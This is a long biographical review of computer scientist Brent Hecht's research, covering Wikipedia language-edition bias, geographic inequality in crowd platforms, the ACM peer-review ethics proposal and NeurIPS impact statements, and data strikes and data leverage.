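# Brent Hecht's career: from research on Wikipedia and geography to applied science at Microsoft

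## Education and doctoral research, 2002–2013

Brent Hecht is a computer scientist who studies what the public writes, maps and rates online, and the effects of using that material as software's source of information about the world. He has worked at Microsoft since 2019 as a director of applied science and, according to his website, is also an affiliate associate professor at Northwestern University. He came from geography to human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computing systems and how those systems should be designed.

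### Training in two subjects

According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, Hecht attended Macalester College in St. Paul, Minnesota, from 2002 to 2005 and earned Bachelor of Arts degrees with honors in computer science and geography, with Laura Smith as his adviser. He then completed a Master of Arts in geography at the University of California, Santa Barbara (2005–2007) under Martin Raubal and Keith Clarke, and during that time made a research visit to the Institute for Geoinformatics in Münster, Germany. In 2008 he began a doctorate in computer science at Northwestern. His adviser, Darren Gergle, worked in both computer science and communication studies. Gergle became his most frequent co-author of the period, and the two were still publishing together in 2019.

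By then Hecht had written about Wikipedia from a geographer's perspective. He wanted to know which places its facts were about and where the people who wrote them lived, while many computer scientists of the time treated it as a large free store of facts. A 2007 paper was about generating stories for tourists from Wikipedia articles, and GeoSR, a 2008 system he built with Raubal, let people explore relations between topics on a map.

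The terms "user-generated content" and "volunteered geographic information" recur in this work. In his doctoral thesis, *The Mining and Application of Diverse Cultural Perspectives in User-Generated Content*, Hecht (2013) acknowledges that user-generated content has no agreed definition. He defines it loosely as large online collections in which individual users have contributed much or all of the material, such as Wikipedia, Twitter, the photo site Flickr and Yelp reviews. The definition excludes e-mail, search logs and other records that companies gather in the background. Volunteered geographic information is the portion of user-generated content that people tie to places, such as OpenStreetMap entries or geotagged photographs. Official agencies had made the world's maps for centuries, and now large numbers of people with no formal training were doing some of that work.

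### Measuring self-focus bias

Wikipedia had more than 250 language editions by 2010, each with its own articles and editors. All of them aim to cover the sum of human knowledge, so in principle they should agree about which places matter. In *Measuring Self-Focus Bias in Community-Maintained Knowledge Repositories* (2009), Hecht and Gergle tested whether they do, using 15 editions with about 8.9 million articles and 217 million links.

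Hecht and Gergle were looking for what they called self-focus bias, which occurs when contributors record what is important and correct to them and to many of their fellow contributors, but not to the contributors of similar collections. They measured it using links between articles. When a French editor links the article on the Second World War to the one on Juno Beach, the editor records a relation between the two subjects, and the Juno Beach article gains an incoming link. Hecht and Gergle assumed that if an article has many incoming links, the edition's contributors consider its subject relevant to many others.

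They took the articles that had a latitude and longitude, counted the links pointing to each, and added up the counts within each country's borders, a routine operation in geographic information systems. The country totals from different editions had an average correlation of only 0.365, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Population explained even less (0.183).

To find out whether home regions accounted for the disagreement, they computed a ratio for each edition. They divided the largest number of links to any country where many people speak the edition's language by the largest number to any other country. A ratio above 1 means that the edition's writers linked more to a home country than to any foreign country. In the English edition, the United States had 1,366,261 links and France, the leading country outside the English-speaking world, had 189,698, which gives a ratio of 7.2.

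Twelve of the 15 editions scored above 1, among them Japanese (6.4), German (6.3) and French (4.2). The English score is perhaps the least impressive, since the United States attracts many links in other editions too. Finland, by contrast, has only about five million people, yet places there drew 55,331 links in the Finnish edition, against 25,664 for places in the United States. The three editions that scored below 1 were Dutch (0.7), Swedish (0.6) and Portuguese (0.3). In the Dutch and Swedish editions, the United States came first and the home country second. Hecht and Gergle tentatively attributed this to the number of Dutch and Swedish speakers who also know English. In the Portuguese edition, Brazil came third behind Italy and the United States, and they suspected that an automated editing program was the cause.

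It is less clear exactly what the ratio measures. An edition with an article on the hamlet of Chicken, Alaska will almost certainly link from it to Alaska and the United States, so a country can gain many links just because editors have written about its small towns. When Hecht and Gergle kept only the places that had articles in all 15 editions, the country totals agreed much better, though still far from perfectly. Both which articles editors write and how they link them seem to matter. Hecht and Gergle also repeated the test with PageRank, an algorithm that gives more weight to links from prominent articles, but had the computing power for only three small editions. The ratio stayed above 1 for Catalan and Finnish but fell from 1.4 to 0.5 for Norwegian. They interpreted this as support, which overstates the evidence, since they tested only three editions and one reversed.

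Attention to home also means inattention elsewhere. No country in sub-Saharan Africa drew a significant total in any edition.

### "The Tower of Babel Meets Web 2.0"

In *The Tower of Babel Meets Web 2.0*, Hecht and Gergle (2010) measured the overlap among the 25 largest Wikipedia language editions they could use, which together had 11 million articles. They challenged an assumption they named the global consensus hypothesis, which holds that every language's encyclopedia covers roughly the same concepts in roughly the same way, and that the English edition, by far the largest, contains nearly everything in the others.

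The count requires matching articles about the same concept, such as "World War II" and "Zweiter Weltkrieg." Wikipedia's editors add links between such articles, but not consistently. Hecht and Gergle wrote an algorithm, Conceptualign, that starts from one article, follows every cross-language link it can reach, and labels all the articles it finds as a single concept. A Korean article and a Slovak one match if both connect to the same English article, so nobody needs to know both languages. Bilingual coders checked samples for three language pairs. They found no wrong matches and estimated a 2 to 8 percent chance of missing a correct one.

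| Editions compared | Concepts in one edition only | Concepts in every edition |
|---|---|---|
| All 25 | over 74% | 0.12% |
| Six largest | 77% | 1.5% |
| Three largest | about 80% | 7% |

The 0.12 percent of concepts (6,966) found in every edition is the most striking figure here, but probably the weakest evidence against the consensus hypothesis. The smallest edition, Hebrew, had only about 96,000 articles, so the share could not have reached even 2 percent. The large editions provide better evidence, since English had more than three times as many articles as German but covered only about half of the German edition's concepts. Even under the assumptions about missed matches most favorable to the hypothesis, 68.2 percent of concepts appeared in only one language.

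Two editions may also cover the same concept and write different things about it. To compare such articles, Hecht and Gergle looked at the other concepts each one linked to. They divided the number of linked concepts that both articles had in common by the number in the article with fewer links:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

The average over about 217,000 pairs was 0.41. The Spanish article on psychology, for instance, had a section on Latin America's contribution that the German one lacked. Some of the gap came from differences in linking rather than content, though. Both articles discussed biology, but only the Spanish one linked to it.

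Differences between Wikipedia's language editions matter to software because many programs used a single edition, nearly always English, as their source of general knowledge. Hecht and Gergle tested one popular technique, Explicit Semantic Analysis, which scores how closely two concepts are related by comparing the Wikipedia articles associated with each. They built versions of it on ten editions and used them to score 2,000 pairs of concepts. The scores had a mean correlation of 0.13 across languages. Thessaloniki and Iraq scored as much more closely related in English than in German, because the English article on triumphal arches mentioned an arch in each place and the German one mentioned only Thessaloniki's.

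A second experiment, with 10,000 random articles per language, helps separate the effect of language from chance. Excluding pairs that matched a concept with itself, versions built on different random sets of English articles agreed at 0.42, compared with 0.18 for versions in different languages. The technique was therefore noisy even within English, and changing the language reduced agreement considerably further.

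Hecht and Gergle's practical example was an existing program that used English Wikipedia to group the topics of a live conversation on a shared screen. For a multinational team, it would group them as the native English speakers might. Hecht and Gergle wanted programs that could switch between editions or draw on several at once. They disagreed with researchers who proposed copying missing material from one edition to another. Danish readers may have little use for a section on Latin American psychology, and, unsurprisingly, only 40 percent of the editions had an article on minor league baseball. The paper won a best paper award at CHI, a leading HCI conference.

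### Omnipedia

Omnipedia was a program of this kind. Patti Bao, also at Northwestern, was first author of the paper on it, with Hecht second and Gergle last. *Omnipedia* (Bao, Hecht and colleagues, 2012) describes how a reader types in a concept and the program gathers the articles on it from up to 25 editions. The program extracts the topics each article discusses and draws every topic as a circle, which is small and in one color if only one edition mentions it, and larger and multicolored if many do. Clicking on a circle brings up the relevant passages in machine translation.

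For "Conspiracy theory", the large circles included Freemasonry, the United States and the Central Intelligence Agency. The small circles included Palestinian political violence, which appeared only in the Hebrew edition, and the Algerian War, which appeared only in the French edition.

Bao and colleagues repaired two faults in the earlier method. The first was that chains of cross-language links can drift from one topic to another. "High school" connects to "Secondary school" and, through further links, to "Primary school", "Etiquette" and diplomatic protocol. This affected only 1 percent of concepts, but they tended to be the general ones that people look up, so the team wrote a procedure to split them. The second fault was missing links, which had made the 2010 comparison less clear. If the Spanish article on conspiracy theories has no link to UFOs, the program searches its text for the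 Spanish term and its synonyms, and finds "OVNI". This raised the number of topics per article by about half on average. Even after the repair, the English edition lacked roughly 60 percent of the topics that the editions together discussed under a given concept, which makes the earlier finding much harder to dismiss.

Twenty-seven people tried the program in a laboratory for half an hour each. Among the 11 who had little or no command of any language but English, 36 percent of the topics they clicked on were absent from the English edition. Several participants looked for national slants but mostly did not find the extremes they expected. One assumed that the German edition would gloss over the support Siemens gave the Nazis, but found that its passage on the subject was the most detailed of all. The study shows that curious people will explore other editions when given the tool, but not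 whether ordinary readers would seek it out.

### Two internships in 2010

Hecht spent the summer of 2010 at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California, working with Ed Chi and Lichan Hong. They studied the "location" box in Twitter profiles, which researchers and companies had been treating as reliable geographic data. For *Tweets from Justin Bieber's Heart* (2011), Hecht, Hong and colleagues drew a random sample of 10,000 active users who tweeted in English, and two coders read what each user had typed in the box.

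Thirty-four percent of users did not give a real place, including 18 percent who left the location field blank and 16 percent who wrote something else. These figures exclude coordinates that phone apps had filled in automatically for about 11.5 percent of users. Sixty-one users declared their devotion to the singer Justin Bieber. Yahoo's geocoder, a standard tool for turning place names into coordinates, assigned a position to 82.1 percent of the 1,380 entries with no usable geography. For example, it placed "Middle Earth" north of Lubbock, Texas.

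The team then tested whether users' tweets gave away their location regardless, and found that they did, perhaps without the users knowing. They trained a simple classifier on word counts, favoring words that people in one region used far more than everyone else. Given equal numbers of users from four countries, it identified the right country 72.7 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. For 18 American states, it was right 30 percent of the time, compared with under 6 percent for guessing. The gain was smaller on a sample with Twitter's real mix of countries, where the classifier scored 88.9 percent and answering "United States" every time would have scored 82.1 percent.

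That fall Hecht moved to Microsoft Research in Redmond, Washington, where he worked under Meredith Morris and Jaime Teevan. It was his first work with Teevan, who later became a close collaborator at Microsoft. People had begun asking their Facebook friends questions that a search engine could often answer faster. In *SearchBuddies*, Hecht, Teevan and colleagues (2012) tried bringing a search engine into these conversations by building two automated accounts that users could add as friends. Investigator replied to a question with a link to a web page. Social Butterfly named friends of the asker who might know the answer, based on where they had lived or the interests in their profiles.

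During a 67-day sign-up period, 122 people joined, most of them through personal contacts of the researchers or of earlier users. The program treated any post with a question mark as a question and found 262, of which human judges accepted 190 as genuine. Investigator answered 58 and Social Butterfly answered 70. Users clicked on well over half of the links, but they deleted 19 percent of Investigator's replies and 24 percent of Social Butterfly's. One user asked for a dim sum restaurant in San Francisco and got the Wikipedia page on dim sum. Another compared the program to "the annoying friend you silently delete". Users liked irrelevant answers if they were funny. Because the group was small and friendly, these reactions are more informative than the percentages.

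In June 2011, Hecht, Morris, Teevan and their colleague Dan Liebling filed for a patent on designating automated agents as friends in a social network. It was granted in March 2018.

### The thesis

Hecht submitted his thesis in March 2013, with Gergle, Doug Downey, Mike Horn and Eytan Adar on the committee. It brought together the Wikipedia and Twitter studies, work on how close Flickr and Wikipedia contributors are to the places they cover, and a second application, Atlasify, which showed on a map how a search term related to other things and explained each relation. Hecht mainly warned that a system that uses one culture's user-generated content as its "brains" can become biased toward that culture's viewpoint. He has since called this early work central to identifying algorithmic bias.

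In his thesis, Hecht also tried to explain why the differences arise, which the papers had mostly not done. He borrowed the psychologist Herbert Clark's idea that a cultural community is a set of people with shared expertise that outsiders lack. For example, Bostonians know about the Red Sox and tweet about them, so a classifier can place these users in Massachusetts. The theory fits language editions less well, since English speakers in Texas and Bangalore may have little in common beyond the language. Hecht argued that each language contains many smaller communities whose members write about what they know. Fans of American country music, for instance, are far more numerous among English speakers than among Spanish speakers. This explanation is plausible, but he left it to future work to separate the effect of these communities from that of language itself.

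Northwestern's Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science gave the thesis its best dissertation award for 2013.

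## Assistant professor at Minnesota's GroupLens lab, 2013–2016

In 2013 Hecht became an assistant professor of computer science and engineering at the University of Minnesota. He joined GroupLens, a lab that studies social computing and recommender systems and runs the film recommendation site MovieLens. The lab's website described him as one of its co-leaders.

Hecht's main colleagues at GroupLens were Loren Terveen and Joseph Konstan. Terveen co-wrote many papers and co-advised doctoral students with him, and both taught online courses in user interface design with him. Hecht also worked with Shilad Sen, a computer scientist at Macalester College, where Hecht had been an undergraduate. They and a student, Toby Li, built WikiBrain, a software library for analyzing Wikipedia. Johannes Schöning, then at Hasselt University in Belgium, had been publishing with Hecht since 2007, often on maps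 and navigation.

### Where gig workers will go

TaskRabbit is a website on which people hire strangers to run errands, assemble furniture and do other small jobs. In *Avoiding the South Side and the Suburbs*, Thebault-Spieker, Terveen and Hecht (2015) asked which parts of the Chicago area TaskRabbit workers would serve, and at what price. In spring 2014 they posted a survey on the site as an ordinary paid job, and 40 workers completed it.

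Each worker marked their home census tract (an area of about 4,000 people) and the tracts they visited at least once a month on a map. The survey showed them 20 tracts in Cook County, which contains Chicago and many of its suburbs. Each tract came with a five-minute job, such as photographing the signs at an intersection or asking a homeowner one question about local politics. The worker either named a fair price or ticked a box to refuse. The researchers based their statistics on the 14 tracts per worker that the survey had picked at random.

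Workers refused 34 percent of the jobs. The researchers fitted a logistic regression, which models the odds of acceptance (the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no). Doubling a tract's median household income multiplied the odds by 2.38, and each hour of travel multiplied them by 0.043. Thebault-Spieker and colleagues described both figures as changes in likelihood, which makes the income effect sound larger than it is. A job with a 50 percent chance of acceptance would have a chance of about 70 percent in an area with twice the income. The effect of distance is very large whether the figure is read as a change in odds or in likelihood. A job with a 90 percent chance next door would have a chance of about 28 percent an hour away.

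An hour of travel also added about $10 to the price. An area's income had no significant effect on price, but people in poor areas would probably still pay more because the workers lived far away. Only one of the 40 workers lived well inside the low-income South Side. Hecht and Terveen (2017) later blamed this partly on sign-up requirements such as a background check and a bank account.

Workers who explained their refusals often mentioned crime. One highly rated worker turned down every job south of the city center "purely for safety concerns". Violent crime and income had a correlation of -0.70 within Chicago, so it is hard to tell which one workers were responding to. Seventy-eight percent of women refused at least one job, compared with 53 percent of men.

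The sample was only forty people in one county, and the jobs were hypothetical and very short. Few people would drive an hour for five minutes' work, so distance probably matters less for longer jobs.

### Who labels the data

Researchers who build language software test it against a set of correct answers, called a gold standard. By 2015 many were buying these answers from workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. A 2008 study had found that Mechanical Turk workers gave much the same answers as other annotators, faster and for less money. In *Turkers, Scholars, “Arafat” and “Peace”*, Sen, Giesel and colleagues (2015) tested whether this was true of semantic relatedness, the measure of how closely two concepts are connected that Hecht had used in his doctoral work.

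Seventy-two scholars and 39 Mechanical Turk workers gave 7,921 ratings of how related pairs of concepts were, from 0 (unrelated) to 4 (strongly related). Fifty pairs came from WordSim353, a standard test set of general knowledge, and 150 came from history, biology and psychology.

On the general pairs, crowdworkers and scholars mostly agreed. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.91, close to the 0.94 that the researchers estimated for two samples of the same group. There were exceptions, such as "Arafat" and "peace", which crowdworkers rated 0.33 on average and scholars rated 2.38. On the specialist pairs, the correlation between crowdworkers and scholars rating their own field fell to 0.76. These scholars saw connections that crowdworkers missed, and gave a rating of 0 only 4 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for crowdworkers.

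Sen and colleagues then ran three algorithms against each group's ratings. An algorithm that Hecht and colleagues had published in 2012, which combines the scores of several simpler methods, performed best on WordSim353. Its correlation with the human ratings was 0.76, compared with 0.69 for Explicit Semantic Analysis and 0.59 for a method based on Wikipedia links. On the 50 psychology pairs, it reached 0.67 when the researchers trained and tested it on crowdworkers' ratings but only 0.22 when they used psychologists' ratings, on which the other two methods did better. A developer who was building a tool for psychologists and tested it on Mechanical Turk could have chosen the worst of the three algorithms.

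The reversal happened only in psychology, though, and the results for historians and biologists were less dramatic. A conventional test of the gap between 0.67 and 0.22 fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). A test that compared the errors pair by pair gave a much clearer result, with the crowdworker version closer on 36 of the 50 pairs and the psychologist version closer on 11. The evidence that people disagree is stronger because it covers all three fields. Sen and colleagues recommended that researchers report accuracy for each community instead of a single figure. The paper won a best paper award at CSCW, a conference on collaborative computing.

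### Rural places in Wikipedia and OpenStreetMap

Hecht's doctoral work on self-focus bias had compared countries. *Not at Home on the Range* (Johnson, Lin and colleagues, 2016) compared urban and rural areas within the United States and within China, using Wikipedia and the volunteer-made map OpenStreetMap. The American part covered 218,709 Wikipedia articles about places in 3,109 counties.

To find out who wrote these articles, the team traced the words in each current version to the accounts that added them. They counted an editor as locally focused on a county if at least 10 percent of that person's edits to articles about places concerned that county. As a check, two coders read the contributions to 25 articles about very rural places. They found rich local detail, such as history and culture, in 61.3 percent of the text from locally focused editors and 24.0 percent of the text from others.

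| Wikipedia articles about places in: | Core urban counties | Entirely rural counties |
|---|---|---|
| Text by locally focused editors | 37.6% | 4% |
| Text by bots or batch-editing tools (median) | 4.5% | 23.4% |
| Potential local editors per article | 2,238 | 467 |

The 10 percent rule may exaggerate the gap in local focus, since an editor has more chances to qualify in a county with hundreds of articles. But Wikipedia editors also gave rural articles lower quality grades, and rural features in OpenStreetMap had fewer descriptive tags. In the United States, these differences remained after the team controlled for income, age, race, voting and occupation.

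Rural counties nevertheless had more articles per resident than urban ones. Johnson and colleagues found that much of the rural text came from bots, which often fill in census statistics, and from people passing through. Many earlier studies of bias had relied on article counts, which alone would suggest that Wikipedia favored the countryside.

They attributed this to rural areas having too few residents to describe everything there. Wikipedia's editors want an article on every incorporated town, so Orrtanna, Pennsylvania, with 173 residents, needs one just as New York City does. Recruiting rural volunteers would help only a little, because they would have to take part at rates orders of magnitude higher than city dwellers do. The team instead suggested improving bots, which many Wikipedia editors dislike, and asking city volunteers to "adopt" a rural region.

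The Chinese evidence is weaker. Urban content there was better in the simple comparison, but none of the four quality measures showed a significant urban advantage once the team controlled for education and other population characteristics. Johnson and colleagues also used China to show what happens without bots. Chinese law restricts detailed geographic data, so volunteers could not import official maps in bulk as Americans had done. Rural areas had fewer mapped roads and other lines per person than cities, although that difference also disappeared with the controls.

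### Emoji and the CAREER award

Hecht's widest press coverage of the period came from a study of emoji. *“Blissfully happy” or “ready to fight”* (Miller, Thebault-Spieker and colleagues, 2016) analyzed how 304 people rated the emotion in 22 popular emoji, each as drawn by Apple, Google, Microsoft, Samsung and LG. When two people rated the same image, they disagreed 25 percent of the time on whether it was positive, neutral or negative. People disagreed more when they rated different companies' versions of the same emoji. For "grinning face with smiling eyes", participants described Google's drawing as "blissfully happy" and Apple's as "ready to fight". Participants saw each emoji without surrounding text, though such text might have made its meaning clearer. The Washington Post, NPR, Time, Le Monde and many others covered the study.

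In 2016 Hecht received a CAREER award, which the National Science Foundation gives to early-career faculty. It provided $458,079 from 2016 to 2021 for a project called "Understanding and Addressing Geographic Inequalities in Location-Aware Technologies". Location-aware technologies, such as online maps and ride-hailing apps, use the locations of people or things. The TaskRabbit and rural studies had already shown two inequalities that such a project could address: some places had fewer willing workers, and some had poorer information. Most of the award period fell after Hecht moved to Northwestern.

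### The claim about algorithmic bias

On his website, Hecht describes his early work as "central in identifying what we now call 'algorithmic bias'". Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in how well or fairly a computing system serves different groups or places.

Researchers had identified the general problem well before Hecht began. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum defined a biased system as one that systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favor of others. They traced bias to existing social prejudices, technical constraints, and uses the designers had not foreseen. By 2008, Dino Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini were publishing methods for finding and preventing discrimination in data mining. In 2013, the year Hecht finished his thesis, Latanya Sweeney reported that online searches for names associated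 with Black Americans were more likely to bring up ads suggesting an arrest record.

Hecht's contribution was about the data that systems learn from. By 2010 he and Gergle had used Wikipedia's language editions to produce early experimental evidence that software can reflect the outlook of the people who wrote its source material. But they did not test whether the software worked less well for any group of users.

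The 2015 labelling study came closer, because it compared algorithms with the judgments of different groups of people. The rural study measured the content itself and inferred that software using it would have trouble telling rural places apart. The TaskRabbit study examined workers' own choices, so it is evidence of unequal service on a platform but not of a biased algorithm.

Other researchers also found gaps in material written by the public. Muki Haklay and colleagues, whom Thebault-Spieker and colleagues cite, found that OpenStreetMap tended to cover the most deprived parts of Britain less well. Several studies that Johnson and colleagues cite found that Wikipedia had more content about men than about women.

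Hecht's claim is therefore reasonable for one branch of the subject, the cultural and geographic bias that systems inherit from user-generated content. He was among the first to test it experimentally, and he worked on it for years. "Central" is too strong for algorithmic bias as a whole, where he was an early contributor to a problem that others had already defined.

### Doctoral students

Doctoral students led much of this research, and Hecht's CV lists their later jobs. Isaac Johnson, first author of the rural study, became a researcher at the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia. Morten Warncke-Wang, who studied whether Wikipedia's best articles are the ones people most want to read, also went on to work at the foundation, as a research fellow. Hannah Miller Hillberg, who led the emoji study as Hannah Miller, became an assistant professor at the University of Wisconsin–Oshkosh.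 Allen Lin, second author of the rural study, became a researcher at Google.

Jacob Thebault-Spieker, who led the TaskRabbit study, became an assistant professor at the University of Wisconsin. He completed his dissertation, *Understanding Geographic Bias in Crowd Systems* (2017), at Minnesota under Terveen and Hecht, more than a year after Hecht had left for Northwestern.

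## Northwestern faculty: the peer review proposal and the data work with Nick Vincent

Hecht returned to Northwestern in 2016 as an assistant professor in both computer science and the School of Communication. According to his CV, he was promoted to associate professor in 2019, the year he joined Microsoft. The CV lists the post as continuing, though it is now an affiliate position.

His lab there is the People, Space, and Algorithms Research Group. Microsoft's staff profile, *Brent Hecht*, describes the aim of his Northwestern research as AI "content ecosystems" that benefit AI's users, the companies that build it, and the people who produce its content and data. That description fits his later work best, since in 2017 he was still publishing on Pokémon GO and on serious accidents involving satellite navigation.

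### The peer review proposal

Hecht was the first chair of the ACM Future of Computing Academy (FCA), a group of early-career professionals within the Association for Computing Machinery, the world's largest scientific computing society. At the FCA's first meeting, in June 2017, many members agreed that researchers did too little about the harms of computing. In March 2018, Hecht and 11 co-authors proposed a remedy in a post on the FCA's blog. They reissued the post as a paper three years later.

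In *It's Time to Do Something*, Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) proposed that peer reviewers, who judge other researchers' papers and grant applications, require computer scientists to discuss the harms of their work as well as the benefits. They complained that computer scientists routinely advertise the benefits and leave out the harms, as if doctors wrote about treatments and never mentioned side effects. Authors could add a "Broader Impacts" section near the end of a paper and would have to support it with citations, as they would any other claim. For example, someone proposing home-care robots would have to discuss the more than one million Americans who work in home health care, and someone with a new use for blockchain would have to discuss its energy consumption.

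Authors would have to cover only "reasonable" impacts. As a first test, Hecht and colleagues suggested including any relevant harm that had already received significant media coverage. The test is easy to apply, but it would miss harms journalists had not yet noticed, which are arguably the ones researchers are best placed to spot.

The proposal would let reviewers reject a paper for misrepresenting its impacts. If a project's harms seemed to outweigh its benefits, the researchers would first suggest laws or further technology that might change that. If nothing could, reviewers should be very critical of a grant application for the work, because taxpayers should not fund research that hurts them. Conferences should still publish a paper about it. But a researcher who kept choosing antisocial projects should find it harder to get a job, tenure or promotion, as a plagiarist does. Hecht and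 colleagues called the proposal a small change to peer review, but that understates the career penalties, which would require someone to decide which research is antisocial. They offered no procedure for making that decision.

While promoting the proposal that summer, Hecht made the comparison with oil and tobacco that attracted much of the attention but is not in the proposal itself. In *The ethics of computer science*, an interview for Nature (Gibney, 2018), he warned that history might judge computer scientists as unfavorably as it judges researchers in those industries. In a July speech quoted in Axios' *Confronting demons of the computer age*, he told colleagues that they could one day tell their grandchildren "we were just doing our jobs", or that theirs was the generation that took responsibility.

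### Objections and replies

Hecht and colleagues expected authors to object that nobody can foresee every use of a technology. They replied that researchers already make predictions whenever they promise benefits, and that many harms are foreseeable. The first reply works well for grant applications that promise many benefits, but less well for theoretical papers that promise none.

Critics raised this objection. Zhedong Zheng, a doctoral candidate in Sydney, told Axios that "bad guys" can always misuse new technology and that researchers cannot control them. Zheng worked on software that follows a person from one camera feed to the next. Axios easily named a good use for it (finding a lost child) and a bad one (mass surveillance by a government), which tends to support Hecht's view that such uses are foreseeable but does not answer Zheng's point about control. A commenter on the technology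 forum Hacker News objected that engineers "are not philosophers" and lack the tools for the job. The proposal's partial answer was that computer scientists should read and cite more social science.

Hecht and colleagues also anticipated three practical problems:

- Authors and reviewers might disagree about what counts as a harm, or how to weigh it against a benefit. They replied that a paper usually only has to list its impacts, so the two sides need not agree on the balance.
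- Some authors would suffer unfairly while standards were developing. They accepted this cost and expected to bear some of it themselves.
- Some authors would paste in boilerplate. They discouraged this, but thought even boilerplate would be better than silence.

### What NeurIPS adopted

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, made the best-known attempt at such a rule. In 2020, according to *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), it required every submission to include a section on the work's broader impact, covering positive and negative consequences for society. Reviewers checked whether the section was adequate but could not reject a paper because of it alone. They could separately flag ethical concerns, and the organizers sent flagged papers with strong technical reviews to a pool of ethics advisers. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports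 that, of 13 such papers, the conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the impact section or remove problematic data.

Microsoft credits Hecht with "a key role in catalyzing" the movement for AI researchers to engage with the effects of their work, and gives NeurIPS authors as an example. The best evidence for this is NeurIPS's own 2020 guidance, which referred authors to Hecht's proposal and one of his blog posts for motivation and advice. The guidance is quoted in *More than 10k scientific papers were retracted in 2023*, a page on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. Quartz also wrote in 2020 that Hecht had helped lay the groundwork for the conference's new rules.

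Other pressures were growing too. The National Science Foundation already required a broader impacts section in grant applications, and some security conferences asked authors how they would handle the vulnerabilities they exposed. Several researchers told Axios that the 2016 US election and worries about AI had been the tipping point. Microsoft's claim is therefore fair for NeurIPS, whose organizers openly drew on the proposal, but harder to establish for the wider movement.

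The requirement for a separate section lasted one year. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced it with a checklist on which authors stated, among other things, whether they had discussed potential negative impacts. The checklist is still compulsory, and according to the current template, NeurIPS will reject papers without it before review (NeurIPS, 2026). Under the current handbook, authors need no "broader impacts" section but should still consider possible harms, which they may discuss anywhere in the paper (NeurIPS, 2026). They may generally answer "No" to a checklist question if they justify it in a sentence or two, whereas a reviewer following the 2018 proposal would demand much more.

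The worry about boilerplate was well founded. *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024), by a researcher who worked on two surveys of the NeurIPS statements, describes many of them as "fairly vacuous", with mentions of privacy or fairness but little engagement with existing research. But Hecht hoped for a slower effect on careers, which the quality of the statements doesn't measure. He told Quartz that having to present a project's harms over and over would affect what people chose to work on.

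According to his website and Microsoft, Hecht also served on the founding executive committee of FAccT, the ACM's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Three of his later papers with Nick Vincent appeared there.

### What Wikipedia is worth to other websites

The FCA proposal depended on researchers policing one another. With Vincent, his doctoral student at Northwestern, Hecht studied how the public could pressure technology companies directly. They reasoned that these companies rely on material people give them for free, so people might be able to bargain with it.

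The first step was to show that the material was valuable. In 2017 Hecht had co-written a study of how Google and Wikipedia depend on each other. In *Examining Wikipedia With a Broader Lens* (2018), Vincent, Isaac Johnson and Hecht studied Wikipedia's relationship with the discussion site Reddit and with Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. They found that Wikipedia content increased visits, engagement and revenue on both sites, but found little evidence that either site contributed to Wikipedia in return. Posts that use Wikipedia may differ from other posts in several ways, so the exact value is uncertain. The paper won a best paper award at CHI.

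In a 2019 study of Google's search results, Wikipedia appeared on more than 80 percent of results pages for some types of query. Hecht's doctoral work had treated Wikipedia's volunteers as a source of bias in software, and in this study they were also unpaid suppliers to some very profitable companies.

### Data strikes and conscious data contribution

In a data strike, users jointly withhold or delete their data to make a company's systems work less well. Vincent, Hecht and Shilad Sen simulated such strikes in *"Data Strikes"* (2019), using film ratings from MovieLens. A recommender system learns from many people's ratings to predict what each person will like. The researchers removed the strikers' ratings, retrained the system on the rest, and measured how much worse its recommendations became.

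In a strike, unlike an ordinary boycott, people can keep using the service. An Amazon customer could go on shopping but stop leaving reviews. Strikers can also target one part of a system, such as its recommendations for a single film genre. But the strikers themselves almost always lose the most, because a system can't tailor results to someone's tastes without a record of them.

The main obstacle is diminishing returns. Ratings improve a recommender less and less as they accumulate, so a company with billions of users may hardly notice if a few million withdraw their data.

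Vincent and Hecht's next idea, conscious data contribution, turns this to the public's advantage. People give their data to a competitor of the company they oppose, and because the competitor starts with little data, even a small group can help it a lot. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021) summarizes the simulations, in which about 20 percent of a system's users could bring a competitor to around 80 percent of the best possible performance.

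If 200,000 of a film site's million users sent copies of their ratings to a new rival, the rival could get most of the way to the best available recommendations. If 800,000 users deleted their ratings instead, the original site would still have data from the other 200,000. It would keep about 80 percent of its best performance if the same curve applied, so the strike would do less damage than its organizers might hope. The curve varies between systems, though, and a strike by the most active users would do more damage than one by a random group.

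Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that the rival may fail even with better recommendations, if it lacks capital or if users find switching too much trouble. In that case the larger company has little reason to change.

### The data leverage framework

*Data Leverage* combined these ideas. Its five authors include Hecht and Hanlin Li, who, like Vincent, was a Northwestern doctoral student. The paper defines data leverage as power derived from computing's dependence on data that people generate. A group uses this power by harming a company's technology, helping a competitor's, or threatening to do either. The paper describes three ways to do this, called data levers.

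| Lever | What people do | Effect of a small group | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data strike | Withhold or delete data | Small | Losing useful services; weak rights to deletion |
| Data poisoning | Supply false or harmful data | Potentially very large | Skill and effort; detection; possible illegality |
| Conscious data contribution | Give data to a competitor | Large | Transferring the data; other people's privacy |

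Data poisoning can be as simple as leaving pop music playing in an empty room to mislead a music service. More technical versions make changes to images that people cannot see but that confuse software trained on them. Vincent and colleagues cite experiments in which poisoning less than 1 percent of the training data meaningfully changed a classifier's performance. However, companies have a strong incentive to look for poisoned data, and if they find and delete it, the poisoning has no more effect than a data strike. Poisoning also involves deception and can harm bystanders. It would be hard to defend poisoning a system that blocks hate speech or supports medical decisions.

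Even after deleting someone's records, a company can keep a model trained on them. Vincent and colleagues therefore wanted deletion laws to cover trained models. They pointed to a 2021 case in which the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete facial recognition models as well as the customer photos used to train them. They also called for laws that let people move their data between companies.

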